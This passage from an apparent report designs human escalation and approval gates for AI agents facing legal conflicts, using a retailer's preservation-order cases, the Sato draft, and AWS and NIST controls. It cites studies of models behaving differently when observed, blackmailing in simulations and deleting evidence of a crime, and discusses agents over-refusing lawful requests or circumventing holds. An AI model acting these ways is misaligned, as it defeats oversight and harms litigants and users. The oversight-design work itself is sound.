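An agent that refuses whenever an action looks illegal will sometimes be wrong. If a human's reply cannot change the result, the agent will keep refusing to delete the 12 records even after a lawyer has explained why the order does not cover them. A refusal can itself be illegal. Lawfare gives the example of a model that has learned that men commit more violent crime and so refuses a man's request that it would grant to a woman. A retail agent that refused more data requests from customers with foreign names would raise the same problem.

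In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts that sought help with violations of the laws of war. Most models refused more than 90% of them, and the best refused more than 98%. But the requests were overtly unlawful, so the results do not show how a model handles a lawful request that merely looks suspicious.

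O'Keefe and colleagues consider two approaches an agent could take when lawyers disagree about the law. It could rely on its own legal reasoning, which may lead it to eccentric conclusions, or it could predict how a court would rule, which ties its conduct to a human authority. Prediction fails for rules that are unlikely ever to reach a court. Even where prediction works, the agent must not treat an act as lawful because the judge might take a bribe or the evidence might stay hidden. In case B the retailer can ask the judge who made the order, which is better than predicting the ruling.

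Strict compliance can also change what a law does in practice. Lawfare warns that automation could apply rarely enforced rules more aggressively than legislators ever intended. An agent that always adopts the strictest interpretation also settles every open legal question against its owner before any court has heard it. O'Keefe and colleagues add that one judge's mistaken ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. They suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges randomly drawn from across the country.

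In 2022, O'Keefe proposed a way to handle legal uncertainty. His agent must recognise when a legal question is uncertain enough to need advice, though it need not know all the law. It then asks a "Counselor", which could be a human lawyer at first and partly or wholly software later. The Counselor estimates how the action would fare in an idealised dispute in which everybody knew the relevant facts, and how bad losing would be. O'Keefe wanted the agent to weigh legal risk heavily but still accept some, because an agent that tolerated none would be useless.

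This is close to the escalation in case B, with the Counselor supplying the legal determination. That determination covers only whether an action is lawful, so somebody at the retailer still has to decide whether to take it. O'Keefe acknowledges that an agent rewarded for favourable advice might withhold inconvenient facts, so the reviewer should check the original records as well as the agent's summary. Lawfare notes that agents should probably consult human lawyers in some situations, but that doing so for every legal question would make the agents far less efficient.

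### Emergencies

Suppose an ambulance service asks the retailer for the address of a customer who has collapsed during a phone call. The disclosure policy blocks the agent from giving it. The operator can waive the policy, and European law probably permits the disclosure, because the GDPR allows processing that is necessary to protect someone's life. In many apparent conflicts between law and urgent need, the law already contains an exception, and the operator has to determine quickly whether it applies.

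Where the law has no exception, someone who breaks it to prevent serious harm may have a defence of necessity, but a court decides that afterwards, and an operator's approval cannot guarantee the result. Automatic refusal is no safer. Lawfare argues that excessive legal caution could make an autonomous weapon refuse to engage a lawful target while the soldiers who rely on it are in danger. An agent that may face emergencies therefore needs both a rule about when to refuse and a fast route to someone who can interpret the law.

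### Whether law is an easier target than values

Hernandez Delgado accepts that the law could impose duties on agents without making them legal persons, and that law has more democratic legitimacy than values chosen by developers. Her main objection is a technical one, that O'Keefe and colleagues give no reason to think training an agent to obey the law is easier than training it to hold good values, and that current methods cannot guarantee either.

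Hernandez Delgado also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. In case B, if the order refers only to "records", an agent that follows the letter might keep all 328 records but strip out the notes that make them useful as evidence. To avoid this, the agent has to understand the order's purpose. She argues that this requires moral and social judgement, which brings back the disagreements about values that the proposal was meant to avoid.

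Supporters have a partial reply. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) presents statutes and court decisions as authoritative sources from which machines can learn, and Lawfare adds that law has established procedures for settling disagreements over what it means. Morality has no comparable procedure. These sources and procedures make it easier to specify what the agent should do, and they give the retailer somewhere to take its question about the 12 records, but they do not show that the agent will comply. They also help little in case C, where each legal system has its own courts and neither can settle the question for the other. Hernandez Delgado lists conflicting legal regimes among the complications that the proposal underrates.

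Hernandez Delgado's most serious concern is an agent that obeys the law only when observed. She cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which five of 25 models treated harmful requests differently depending on whether they appeared to be under evaluation or in use. She also cites Anthropic's tests of 16 models in simulated companies, where explicit prohibitions reduced harmful behaviour such as blackmail but did not eliminate it. These findings are a further reason to enforce limits outside the model, and she reaches a similar conclusion. Legal systems are designed to handle the fact that people sometimes break the law, and she thinks the rules for agents should also plan for violations.

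### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. The February 2025 version prohibited models from engaging in illegal activity, including by taking illegal actions directly, and neither the deployer nor the user could override this rule. Versions from later that year also prohibited models from acting as enforcers of the law, for example by whistleblowing. Under these rules, the agent in case B should refuse to delete a record that the order covers, but should not report the retailer to the court on its own initiative.

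Anthropic relies more on judgement. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, it asks Claude to act as a conscientious professional would, which includes following relevant laws and policies. Claude should generally follow a deployer's reasonable instructions without asking why, but it may decline as a conscientious objector, and no deployer can direct it to take clearly illegal actions against users. Anthropic also rules out unauthorised whistleblowing for now and advises Claude that the best time to pause for human confirmation is usually just before a potentially destructive action.

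Both companies want a model that objects openly and leaves enforcement to people, which suits escalation. Neither document specifies who at the retailer is competent to interpret a preservation order, or how to choose between an American subpoena and European law. OpenAI acknowledged in the first Model Spec, from May 2024, that working out which laws apply is often complex and that the answer depends on where the developer and user are.

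Published rules do not guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI released GPT 4.1 two months after the February 2025 version of its rules, and the model deleted evidence of a crime in all ten runs of Rivasseau's simulation.

### How Germany and Britain handle objections

Section 63 of Germany's Federal Civil Servants Act (*Bundesbeamtengesetz*) makes officials fully and personally responsible for the legality of what they do. An official who doubts that an order is lawful must raise the doubt with their immediate superior without delay. If the superior upholds the order and the doubt remains, the official must take it to the next superior up. If that person confirms the order, the official must carry it out and is no longer personally responsible. The official can demand the confirmation in writing.

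This does not apply if the ordered conduct would violate human dignity, or would be a crime or a regulatory offence that the official can recognise as such. The official must then refuse, and confirmation gives no protection. If delay would be dangerous and the higher superior cannot decide in time, the Act requires the official to act on the immediate superior's demand, subject to the same limits.

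German law thus obliges officials to carry out some orders that they believe to be illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues want refusal instead, but there is a good argument for the German rule, since the official may have misread the law. Confirmation still does not make an unlawful order lawful. People harmed by the order can go to court, and the state generally pays for its officials' breaches of duty. An AI agent has no personal responsibility to be relieved of, so the useful parts of the rule for it are the second opinion from higher up and the limit that no superior can remove.

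In Britain, each government department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers to Parliament for its spending. Under the Treasury's rules in *Managing Public Money*, the accounting officer must object to a proposal that fails any of four tests: regularity (which includes legal authority), propriety, value for money and feasibility. A minister who wants to go ahead anyway must give a written direction. The accounting officer then carries it out, and the minister answers for the decision. A copy goes to the head of the National Audit Office, who normally alerts Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, and the government publishes the direction unless there is a reason for confidentiality.

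In April 2022 the top official at the Home Office, Matthew Rycroft, asked for a ministerial direction on the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. He considered the plan regular and proper, but thought the evidence that it would deter people from crossing the Channel was too uncertain to show value for money. The Home Secretary, Priti Patel, gave the direction. In November 2023 the Supreme Court held the policy unlawful because asylum seekers sent to Rwanda faced a real risk of being returned to countries where they would be in danger. The direction had made Patel answerable for the spending, but it did not affect whether the policy was legal.

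A direction on value for money or feasibility works much like a policy waiver. The government sets aside its own standard in one case, and a named person takes responsibility. The retailer could copy this for case A, including the notice to an auditor. The German procedure is closer to case B because it obtains a second opinion on a legal question, but a superior at the retailer would also have to be competent to answer that question.

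### Who answers for a wrongful override

The operator might wrongly approve the deletion of a record that the order covers. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, employers are generally liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the doctrine applies only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, which makes it awkward to extend to an AI agent that acts alone. With an override, a court can at least examine the human's decision.

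The operator may also be personally liable. Under agency law, people who act for others are liable for their unlawful acts even if their principal ordered them. A promise to perform an unlawful act is unenforceable, so a contract clause requiring the operator to approve whatever management wanted could not oblige her to approve an illegal deletion.

The duty under the preservation order usually rests with the retailer as a party to the lawsuit. In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party had a duty to keep electronic evidence, lost it by not taking reasonable steps, and the evidence can't be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm. The judge may impose the harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable or deciding the case against the retailer,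 only if the retailer intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. Disobeying an explicit order can bring separate sanctions. The retailer therefore risks lighter penalties for an honest misreading of the order than for a deliberate deletion presented as a legal determination, and written reasons can help a court tell them apart.

The agent may also go beyond the approval. If the operator approves 12 deletions and the agent deletes 21 records, the approval does not cover the other nine. The retailer may still be liable for deploying or supervising the agent carelessly, and it may have a claim against the vendor. There is no settled way to judge the agent's own conduct. Lawfare describes a proposal by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis to treat an AI system's conduct as unreasonable if the system causes injury more often than the average for all humans and AI systems doing the same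 activity. If that average were two wrongful deletions per 10,000 and the retailer's agent made five per 10,000, the agent would fail the test.

Some workshop participants feared that placing legal duties on agents would draw attention away from the companies that build them. O'Keefe and colleagues respond that developers and deployers should themselves have a duty to ensure that their agents follow the law. In their prison example, if the AI warden had needed an official's approval to withhold the medicine, and the official had knowingly given it, the prisoner would have had a person to sue.

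## Sending the case to a named person who can decide

Holding the 340 records in case B achieves little unless the question reaches someone who can interpret a preservation order. The retailer has to decide in advance who that person is, what they will see, how long they have to answer, and what happens to the records if they don't answer.

### Choosing the operator

Who is competent to decide depends on the case. The best operator for case B is the lawyer who runs the lawsuit, because she knows what the parties are arguing about and whether the court has since clarified its order. A contracts lawyer would have to learn all of this first. In case C, probably nobody is competent to decide alone. An American litigator can judge the subpoena and a European data protection lawyer can judge the transfer, so the retailer should name both and release nothing until they agree.

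The operator also needs the authority to refuse. If the manager of the customer database can take a refused deletion to a colleague who will approve it, the refusal only delays the deletion. The retailer can prevent this by reopening a refused case only when someone produces new facts, and only for review by someone at least as competent as the operator who refused it.

The person who wants an action should not decide whether it goes ahead, so some ready-made tools are unsuitable. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes two features of Amazon's agent service that hand a proposed call back to the application for confirmation, and says they suit cases where the end user is also the approver. In case B, that user could be the employee who started the clean-up.

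When a European company faces a privacy question like the one in case C, it is safer for its data protection officer to advise and for someone else to decide. The GDPR protects the officer from instructions and from dismissal for doing the job, but it also forbids giving the officer other tasks that create a conflict of interest. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a conflict may exist if those tasks involve determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data. Deciding whether to send the records in case C could amount to that.

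In-house counsel is independent of the database team but not of the retailer. Outside counsel is a better choice if the 340 records might damage the retailer's defence, especially if senior managers want them deleted. The retailer pays outside lawyers too, but losing a client usually harms them less than losing a job would harm an in-house lawyer.

A line manager can grant a policy waiver when the policy belongs to their department and nobody doubts what the law requires. A lawyer must decide instead when the answer depends on interpreting a statute, a court order or a contract. Case A needs a lawyer to confirm that the order is genuine and list the records it covers, and then the owner of the disclosure policy to waive it for those records. If the owner refuses, the retailer disobeys the court, so the general counsel (the company's chief lawyer) needs the power to grant the waiver anyway.

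The retailer itself should name the deputies who cover for operators on holiday. Blycha and colleagues cite the common-law rule that a human agent may not pass on delegated authority without the principal's express or implied consent, except for purely ministerial acts. The rule protects the principal's choice of whose judgement to rely on. For example, a lawyer can ask a paralegal to look up 12 purchase histories, but she shouldn't leave the paralegal to decide what the order covers. Blycha and colleagues also warn that an approval given through a chat service such as Slack leaves it unclear whether the approver had the authority to give it. A register of operators and the kinds of case each may decide would make that clear in advance.

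Cost is a reason to reserve lawyers for questions of law. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the software company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding on a banking customer-service agent. Human oversight accounted for 70% to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, and the text that the model processes accounted for 20% to 25%.

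### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act makes some of these qualifications compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies, stay aware that they may over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

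Neither provision sets a deadline for answering or requires the overseer to be independent of the person who wants a result. Article 14 sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. In those cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

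High-risk systems are those put to sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and law enforcement, and those in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for the products. An agent that looks up, exports and deletes a retailer's customer records is probably in neither group, but it would be in the first if the retailer also used it to screen job applicants. The Act therefore probably does not bind the retailer in cases A to C, but it still offers a sensible standard for choosing operators.

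Sato presents the Human Escalation Mechanism as the technical specification for the oversight that Article 14 requires. A deployer should not rely on this claim for compliance, because Sato's table of correspondences cites a subparagraph, 14(3)(e), that is not in the Act, and places automatic logging under Article 14 instead of Article 12. Sato does caution that the draft is not legal advice.

Singapore's approach is voluntary. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper with industry participants on Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work* describes SAFR as a set of checkpoints that verify and record an agent's proposed actions before the agent executes them. One checkpoint checks whether the agent is registered, and another determines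 which controls apply to the action. The framework also addresses when a system should bring in human oversight, according to WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents*. A deployer has to consult the white paper for the specific conditions that trigger oversight and for any rule on who must answer.

SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), so it does not bind banks. MAS has since released open-source software that implements SAFR, according to Tan's *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (2026). Tan also quotes MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, as wanting banks to ensure that agents act within users' instructions, institutional policies and risk limits while complying with regulation.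 A bank can ensure all of this only when its policies do not conflict with regulation.

The next phase of SAFR may help with routing. The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* reports that MAS plans a "know your agent" protocol to tell banks whom an agent represents and what authority it has. A bank that received a doubtful instruction from an agent could then ask the right customer.

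### The hold

Sato's draft describes the full process from a blocked action to a human's answer, but it has little standing. It is a single-author Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF has not endorsed it, and the September 2026 version expires on 5 March 2027. Sato acknowledges that he published an earlier version with no text in the section on time limits and restored the text in the next version.

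When an escalation begins, enforcement software outside the agent puts the session on hold. It then rejects every request to change the held object, from any agent, even if the policy engine would have allowed it. The agent may still read data, check the escalation's status and plan its next steps, but it cannot see who will decide. Sato also requires that anything the agent writes to the operator during the hold go through the enforcement software, which makes it harder for the agent to lobby the operator privately.

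Each object can have only one open escalation. If another trigger fires during the wait, the software adds it to the existing request and sends the operator the updated version. The retailer would have to register the batch in case B as one object, because 340 separate objects could produce 340 escalations.

The hold stops only software that goes through the enforcement layer. A nightly script that purges expired records directly from the database could delete them while the lawyer was still reading the order. To prevent this, the retailer could have the hold set a marker on each record that every deletion job must check.

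Developers can also build the hold with AWS Step Functions, a service in which a workflow issues a token and pauses until an approval application returns the token with a result. AWS warns that code waiting for a reviewer must not block the agent's health signal, because its agent runtime ends a session after 15 minutes without that signal. A lawyer may need two days, so the hold should not depend on the agent's session staying open.

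### What the request contains

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends that a review request include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the execution history. AWS warns in other guidance that sending only the proposed action turns the review into a formality. Sato's request also contains the agent's stated confidence, the actions that approval would make available, the list of people who may decide and the time limit for each. The enforcement software signs the request so recipients can detect tampering.

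For a conflict between jurisdictions, Sato requires a summary that names the countries, describes the conflict, gives the text of each country's requirement and lists the available ways to resolve it. This fits case C well. It does not fit case B, because the entries are sorted by country and one side of that conflict is the retailer's own policy. The retailer would have to define a similar summary with one entry for the policy and one for the order. The request for case B might then look like this:

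| Part of the request | Contents |
|---|---|
| Blocked action | Delete 340 customer records |
| Current state | All 340 on hold since Monday, 09:12; none deleted |
| What the policy requires | The retention clause in full, with the date on which each record expired |
| What the law may require | The operative paragraph of the preservation order, with links to the whole order and any later clarification |
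| Question for the operator | Which of these 340 records, if any, does the order cover? |
| Facts checked | The order names one product and the years 2021 to 2023. Purchase data list that product for 328 customers in those years and no purchases at all for 12. |
| Facts not checked | Whether the purchase data include returned goods and sales in shops |
| Effect of a mistake | Deleting a covered record may permanently destroy evidence. Keeping an uncovered record delays its deletion. |
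| Choices | Delete all 340 (only if the order covers none); delete some and keep the rest; keep all 340; keep all 340 and ask the court |
| Legal deadline | None found for the deletion; European customers' erasure requests not checked |
| Who decides | The lawyer running the case (24 hours), then her deputy (24 hours), then the general counsel (48 hours) |
| If nobody answers | The records stay on hold and the system alerts the head of compliance |

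The agent should ask the operator which records the order covers, because that question calls for a legal determination. Asking "Approve this deletion?" invites the operator to treat the matter as a waiver. Listing the unchecked facts is just as important, since an operator who assumes the purchase data are complete may release a record that the order covers.

Sato requires a request that offers options to list between two and five, in random or alphabetical order, and to state what each one will do and whether anyone can undo it. The request may say "This action will delete the booking record" but may not add "unfortunately". If the agent's description is slanted, the enforcement software must replace it with a neutral one. Sato still lets the software mark one option as recommended, though this could influence an operator more than a word like "unfortunately" would.

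The operator in case B needs to see the actual records, but emailing 340 customers' details would itself be a privacy risk. Sato requires notifications to omit personal information that the decision does not need. AWS suggests storing the full context securely and showing it in the application where the reviewer approves or denies the action. Reviewers who answer by email can receive a link that expires soon.

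### The chain and its time limits

The people in Sato's chain receive the request one after another. The draft does not specify how to deliver it, so the retailer could use email, a phone notification or a messaging service. If delivery fails, the system moves to the next person without waiting for the time limit. It counts a request as delivered once the channel acknowledges it, but that does not show that anybody read it, since a mail server can accept a message for a lawyer who is on a plane.

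Each person has a time limit of at least 60 seconds, and when it expires, the next person must be notified within 30 seconds. An operator who needs longer may defer once per escalation, with a reason, for up to the length of the original limit. If the three people in the request above all use their full time, the chain takes $24 + 24 + 48 = 96$ hours, or 192 hours if each also defers for the maximum time. Eight days is acceptable in case B because the records are safe in the meantime. The limits count elapsed seconds, not working hours, so a 24-hour limit that begins on Friday evening can expire before the lawyer is back at work.

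The reminders could also cut the operator's time short. By default, the system sends one after five minutes without activity from her. After the third unanswered reminder, it must treat her time as over, even if most of the limit remains. If reminders follow at five-minute intervals, a lawyer who has 24 hours to decide but spends about 20 minutes reading the order on paper could lose the chance to decide. The retailer would need to set the interval to at least eight hours to give her the full day.

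In the June 2026 version, Sato recommended staffing the chain with people who had explicitly accepted responsibility for answering on time. He warned that someone who approves everything without real review does not provide effective oversight. The September version leaves the obligations of people in the chain to a future document.

### When nobody answers

Silence must never count as approval, because it does not show that anyone opened the request. A legal determination also needs reasons that a court could examine later, and silence provides none. If approval were automatic, an employee who wanted the records gone could also start the clean-up on the evening before a public holiday and let the time limits expire.

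Sato applies this principle to certain actions. If an action needs someone's consent to use their data, a timeout always means denial. High-stakes actions in medicine, aviation and nuclear operations can never run until a human has approved them. For other escalations, the deployer chooses in advance whether the system responds to a timeout by contacting the next person, suspending the object, ending the agent's session or approving the action automatically.

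Sato allows automatic approval only if the policy engine also permits the action. The deployer cannot use this setting for actions it has classed as high-value or for cases that a written policy sent to a human. However, the draft does not expressly exclude escalations that begin with the agent's own doubts or with a conflict between jurisdictions. The policy engine offers little protection in those escalations, since it may permit the deletion in case B because nobody has loaded the order. A deployer that adopts the draft should disable automatic approval for every legal conflict.

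Once everyone in the chain has failed to answer, the system can no longer grant automatic approval. It either ends the session or, by default, suspends the object until a "governance recovery process" resolves the matter manually. Sato does not specify who runs that process. Without a named person, a suspended case could stall unnoticed, which escalation is supposed to prevent.

AWS lists indefinite stalling as a common mistake and recommends monitoring how many reviews are waiting. It advises sending an unanswered request to a second reviewer, to management or to a safe fallback, which typically means blocking the action. Management could help in case B only if the manager were also competent to interpret the order. Blocking suits case B, but in case A it would continue the disobedience that the escalation was supposed to resolve.

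Blycha and colleagues' section on failure of the escalation channel deals mainly with too many requests. The agent's mandate sets how often it may escalate, and a surge in escalations causes the system to narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver. The section does not say what happens by default when nobody answers a request.

A second approver guards against careless approval but makes a missing answer more likely. Suppose each person has a 90% chance of answering in time, independently of the others. A chain of three, where any one answer is enough, leaves $0.1^3 = 0.1\%$ of cases undecided. A rule that requires answers from two particular people leaves $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ undecided. In practice, people are away at the same time, for example at Christmas, so the chain will leave more than 0.1% undecided. Outside counsel in another country would therefore be a better third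 member than another lawyer from the same office.

### When waiting breaks the law

Holding an action is safe only while the law allows the retailer to wait. Suppose the court order in case A arrives on Monday at 9 a.m. and requires the records by 5 p.m. on Thursday, 80 hours later. If $T_i$ is the time limit for each person in the chain, $E$ the time needed to prepare and send the records and $D$ the time until the deadline, then the limits should satisfy

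$$2\sum_i T_i + E \le D$$

The factor of 2 allows for one full deferral per person. If preparing the export takes 20 hours, the limits can total at most 30 hours, or 10 hours for each of three people. The 96-hour chain from case B would miss the deadline even if nobody deferred.

The system therefore needs the deadline when it sets the limits. Sato's request has fields for a legal reporting deadline and its expiry time, but he requires them only when an agent has observed evidence of grave harm or illegal activity. The retailer should include a deadline in every request that involves a court or a regulator, and record "unknown" if nobody has looked for one.

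Some laws let a company protect itself before the question is settled. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the recipient of an American document subpoena can serve a written objection within 14 days, or before the compliance date if that is sooner. The recipient then doesn't have to produce the disputed documents unless a court orders it. Counsel in case C could object in time while the European question remained open. The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator if feasible, but lets it provide the details in stages. The last person in the chain should have the authority to take such steps or to ask the court for more time.

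An operator can also decide before the deadline becomes urgent. A lawyer who verifies the order on Monday can authorise the export for noon on Thursday unless she withdraws her approval. Her decision then authorises the export even if nobody touches the case again. Blycha and colleagues propose a broader approach. The responsible person writes decisions into machine-readable clauses before the agent acts, which they compare to an investor setting the price at which to sell shares. This could work for the ambulance service's urgent request for an address. Counsel could write a rule that lets the manager on duty release one address after calling the service back on a number the retailer already holds.

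The hardest case is an order that nobody has read by Thursday afternoon, because it could still be genuine or forged. Withholding the records is usually the lesser wrong, since the retailer can still disclose them late and explain the delay to the judge, but it can't retrieve them from a forger. Acting on time may be better when delay would cause the irreversible harm, as with a legally required warning about a dangerous product. In either case, the system should phone people outside the escalation chain well before the deadline, because they may be able to find a lawyer to read the order.

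## The checks an approval must pass before the agent acts

Suppose the lawyer in case B decides that the agent may delete 12 of the 340 records. Someone else may have sent the answer in her name, the agent may apply it to the wrong records, or new purchase data may arrive an hour after she signs. To catch such problems before the deletion, the enforcement software can run a fixed series of checks, called a gate here, and keep the hold in place if any check fails.

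### The gate, step by step

The gate takes as input the escalation request, the operator's answer and the tool call that the agent now proposes. The sequence of checks below is a proposal that combines elements of several published designs. There are no test results for the combined sequence.

1. Verify the operator's identity by checking the signature on the answer against the key registered to her.
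2. Verify her authority. The case must still be open, and she must be entitled to give this type of answer about this rule.
3. Check the type of override. Reject a policy waiver if the blocking rule comes from law, which no approval can set aside.
4. Check the stated basis. The answer must name the document and paragraph it relies on, and the facts that connect them to these records.
5. Check scope and expiry. Every record, tool and recipient in the call must appear in the approval, and the approval must still be in force.
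6. If the action needs a second approver, repeat steps 1 to 5 for a different person.
7. Read the underlying facts again and stop if any of them has changed.
8. Send the call back to the policy engine with the operator's finding added, and stop if the engine denies it.
9. Mark the approval as used and run the call once.

The second evaluation, in step 8, will repeat the first result unless an input has changed, because an engine built as Kaptein and colleagues recommend always gives the same answer to the same inputs. In case B the new input is the lawyer's finding, which changes "covered by the order" from "unknown" to "no" for 12 records and to "yes" for the other 328. In case A the new input is that a verified court order requires the export, and the disclosure rule needs an exception that refers to this fact. A separate rule permitting the export would not help in AWS's engine, where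 a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it.

Step 7 comes late because facts can change after the gate has checked them. In robot simulations, Qin and colleagues found that methods that only filtered actions beforehand detected none of the violations that arose during execution. Continuous monitoring detected 61.3% of them and reduced the share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. Those robots could often recover from a bad start, but a deleted record may be impossible to restore, so the gate should repeat step 7 before each of the 12 deletions.

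In step 9, the system marks the approval as used before it runs the call. If it crashes between the two, somebody has to ask the lawyer again. If it ran the call first, a crash could leave the approval unmarked, and the agent could run the call twice. Deleting a record twice does no extra harm, but exporting the records in case A twice would send customers' data out a second time.

### Case B at the gate

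On Monday afternoon the lawyer has a colleague check the shop sales and returned goods, which the escalation request had listed as unchecked. None of the 12 customers appears in either set. At 4 p.m. she signs a legal determination that the order covers 328 records but not these 12. She cites the operative paragraph and makes the approval valid for 24 hours.

The agent must then submit a new call that lists only the 12 customer numbers. A policy engine permits or denies a call as a whole, so it cannot reduce a request for 340 deletions to 12. If the agent resubmits the original call, that call fails at step 5.

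The retailer requires two approvers for irreversible deletions, so the lawyer's deputy also signs, on Tuesday at 10 a.m. The gate rereads the purchase data, checks whether the court has since issued a clarification, and finds no change. All 12 records are now marked "not covered", so the engine permits the call. If the connection drops after the seventh deletion, the agent may finish the remaining five but cannot use the approval for anything else.

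Suppose a shop uploads its sales late on Monday night, and they show that one of the 12 customers bought the product. The gate stops at step 7. It should send all 12 records back to the lawyer, not just that customer's, because the lawyer relied on the sales data being complete and it was not.

The 328 records she decided to keep are also at risk. In Sato's design, the hold ends once the operator has answered, and after that only the policy engine restricts the agent. If nobody has loaded the preservation order into the engine, the next clean-up may delete all 328. The retailer therefore has to mark these records as protected in the engine before the gate lifts the hold on anything.

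### The answers an operator can give

Sato's Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) defines six types of decision. One of them, approve with payment, only grants an agent more resources when its budget runs short. The other five could all arise in case B:

| Decision | Effect | When the lawyer might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The engine evaluates the blocked action again, and the action runs if permitted | The order covers none of the 340 records |
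| Approve with constraints | The same, with the operator's conditions added to what the engine considers | The order covers 328 of them |
| Redirect | The original action stays blocked and the engine evaluates a different one that the operator names | The agent should move the records to a litigation archive |
| Terminate | The agent's session ends and it loses its authority to act | The agent has tried to get around the hold |
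| Defer | The hold continues and the operator gets more time | She is waiting for the shop sales |

The list has no option for an ordinary refusal. HEM includes "deny", but only when the system seeks clarification or confirmation before an action, and Sato notes that its status is still unsettled. A lawyer who concludes that the order covers all 340 records must either redirect the agent to something harmless or shut down its session. Shutting down the session requires written reasons, but a plain approval usually doesn't. This makes it easier to approve than to refuse, so a deployer that adopts the draft should add a simple refusal and require reasons for approvals.

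"Approve with constraints" suits the 12 records best, but the draft's signatures do not protect the constraints. The operator's signature covers only the case number, her identity, the type of decision and the time, so someone who could alter the message might replace the list of 12 records with all 340 and leave the signature valid. Sato also requires anyone relying on an approval for a specific action to check the enforcement software's signature on the original request. But that request was to delete all 340, so the second signature does not protect the shorter list, and the lawyer should sign the list itself.

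The other problem is how the draft handles expiry. It sensibly allows an action that starts before the constraints expire to finish afterwards. But if the action has not started by then, the draft requires the engine to evaluate it without the constraints. If the engine would otherwise permit the deletion, the limit of 12 no longer applies after 24 hours and the agent could delete the whole batch. The draft also defines an error for attempts rejected because the constraints have expired, but does not explain how to reconcile the two provisions. It would be safer to keep the restriction in force after the approval expires.

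HEM handles repeated answers better. It rejects any decision on a closed case, even if the decision has a valid signature, and logs the attempt. An auditor can then tell whether a second answer was refused or never sent. This check does not stop the agent from acting twice on one approval, so step 9 is still necessary.

### When an operator approves and the engine denies

No HEM decision can override the policy engine. If the operator approves an action and the engine then denies it, the action stays blocked. Sato reasons that the human has authority over whether an action is appropriate in context, while the engine has authority over whether it is permitted.

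This works in case B once somebody has loaded the order correctly. If the lawyer accidentally lists a thirteenth record that the order covers, the engine catches the mistake. The same rule fails in case A. Even after the lawyer confirms the court order and the owner of the disclosure policy approves the export, the engine applies the policy and blocks the export again unless somebody has written an exception. The retailer then disobeys the court despite having followed the protocol. This happens because "permitted" covers both the retailer's handbook and the law, and the retailer can waive only the handbook.

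*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a control that lets a human override an automated block. Control AC-3(10) provides for an "audited override" of automated access controls. Its text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(10) Audited Override Of Access Control Mechanisms*, leaves the organisation to define the conditions for an override and the roles that may use it. The examples given are a threat to human life and an event that threatens the organisation's ability to carry out critical work. Overrides may be used only in such limited circumstances, and the system must generate audit records.

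An audited override suits a policy waiver. For case A, the retailer could set the condition as "a lawyer has verified a court order that names these records" and the role as the owner of the disclosure policy, with the general counsel as a fallback. The ambulance service's request for an address is even closer to NIST's examples. However, AC-3(10) does not distinguish policy from law, so a retailer that set the condition as "urgent business need" and the role as "any director" would give its directors a way to delete evidence.

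Sato's rule suits a legal determination, which should never need to override the engine. If the lawyer is right about the 12 records, correcting the facts removes the denial. If the engine still blocks the deletion, either she is wrong or someone coded the order incorrectly, and a coding error needs fixing for every record it affects.

A deployer can use both designs if it labels each rule as policy or law. The gate would then accept an override of a policy rule, but for a legal rule it would require a corrected fact or rule. It should treat an unlabelled rule as law until someone has checked, because wrongly blocking a waiver usually does less harm than wrongly overriding a court order.

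Overrides should also expire automatically. NIST's catalogue has a similar rule for temporary and emergency accounts, which the system removes or disables after a set period without waiting for an administrator.

### Requiring a second approver

NIST's dual authorisation control, AC-3(2), requires two authorised people to approve chosen actions before the system carries them out. This adds a restriction, unlike an audited override, which lets a blocked action proceed. An organisation can combine the two by requiring two people to approve an override, but approving it together gives them no authority that neither had alone.

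Dual authorization is mainly meant to reduce the risk from insiders. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* suggests rotating the duty so that two people have less opportunity to collude. It also advises organisations to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. The retailer should therefore let one manager release an address to the ambulance service.

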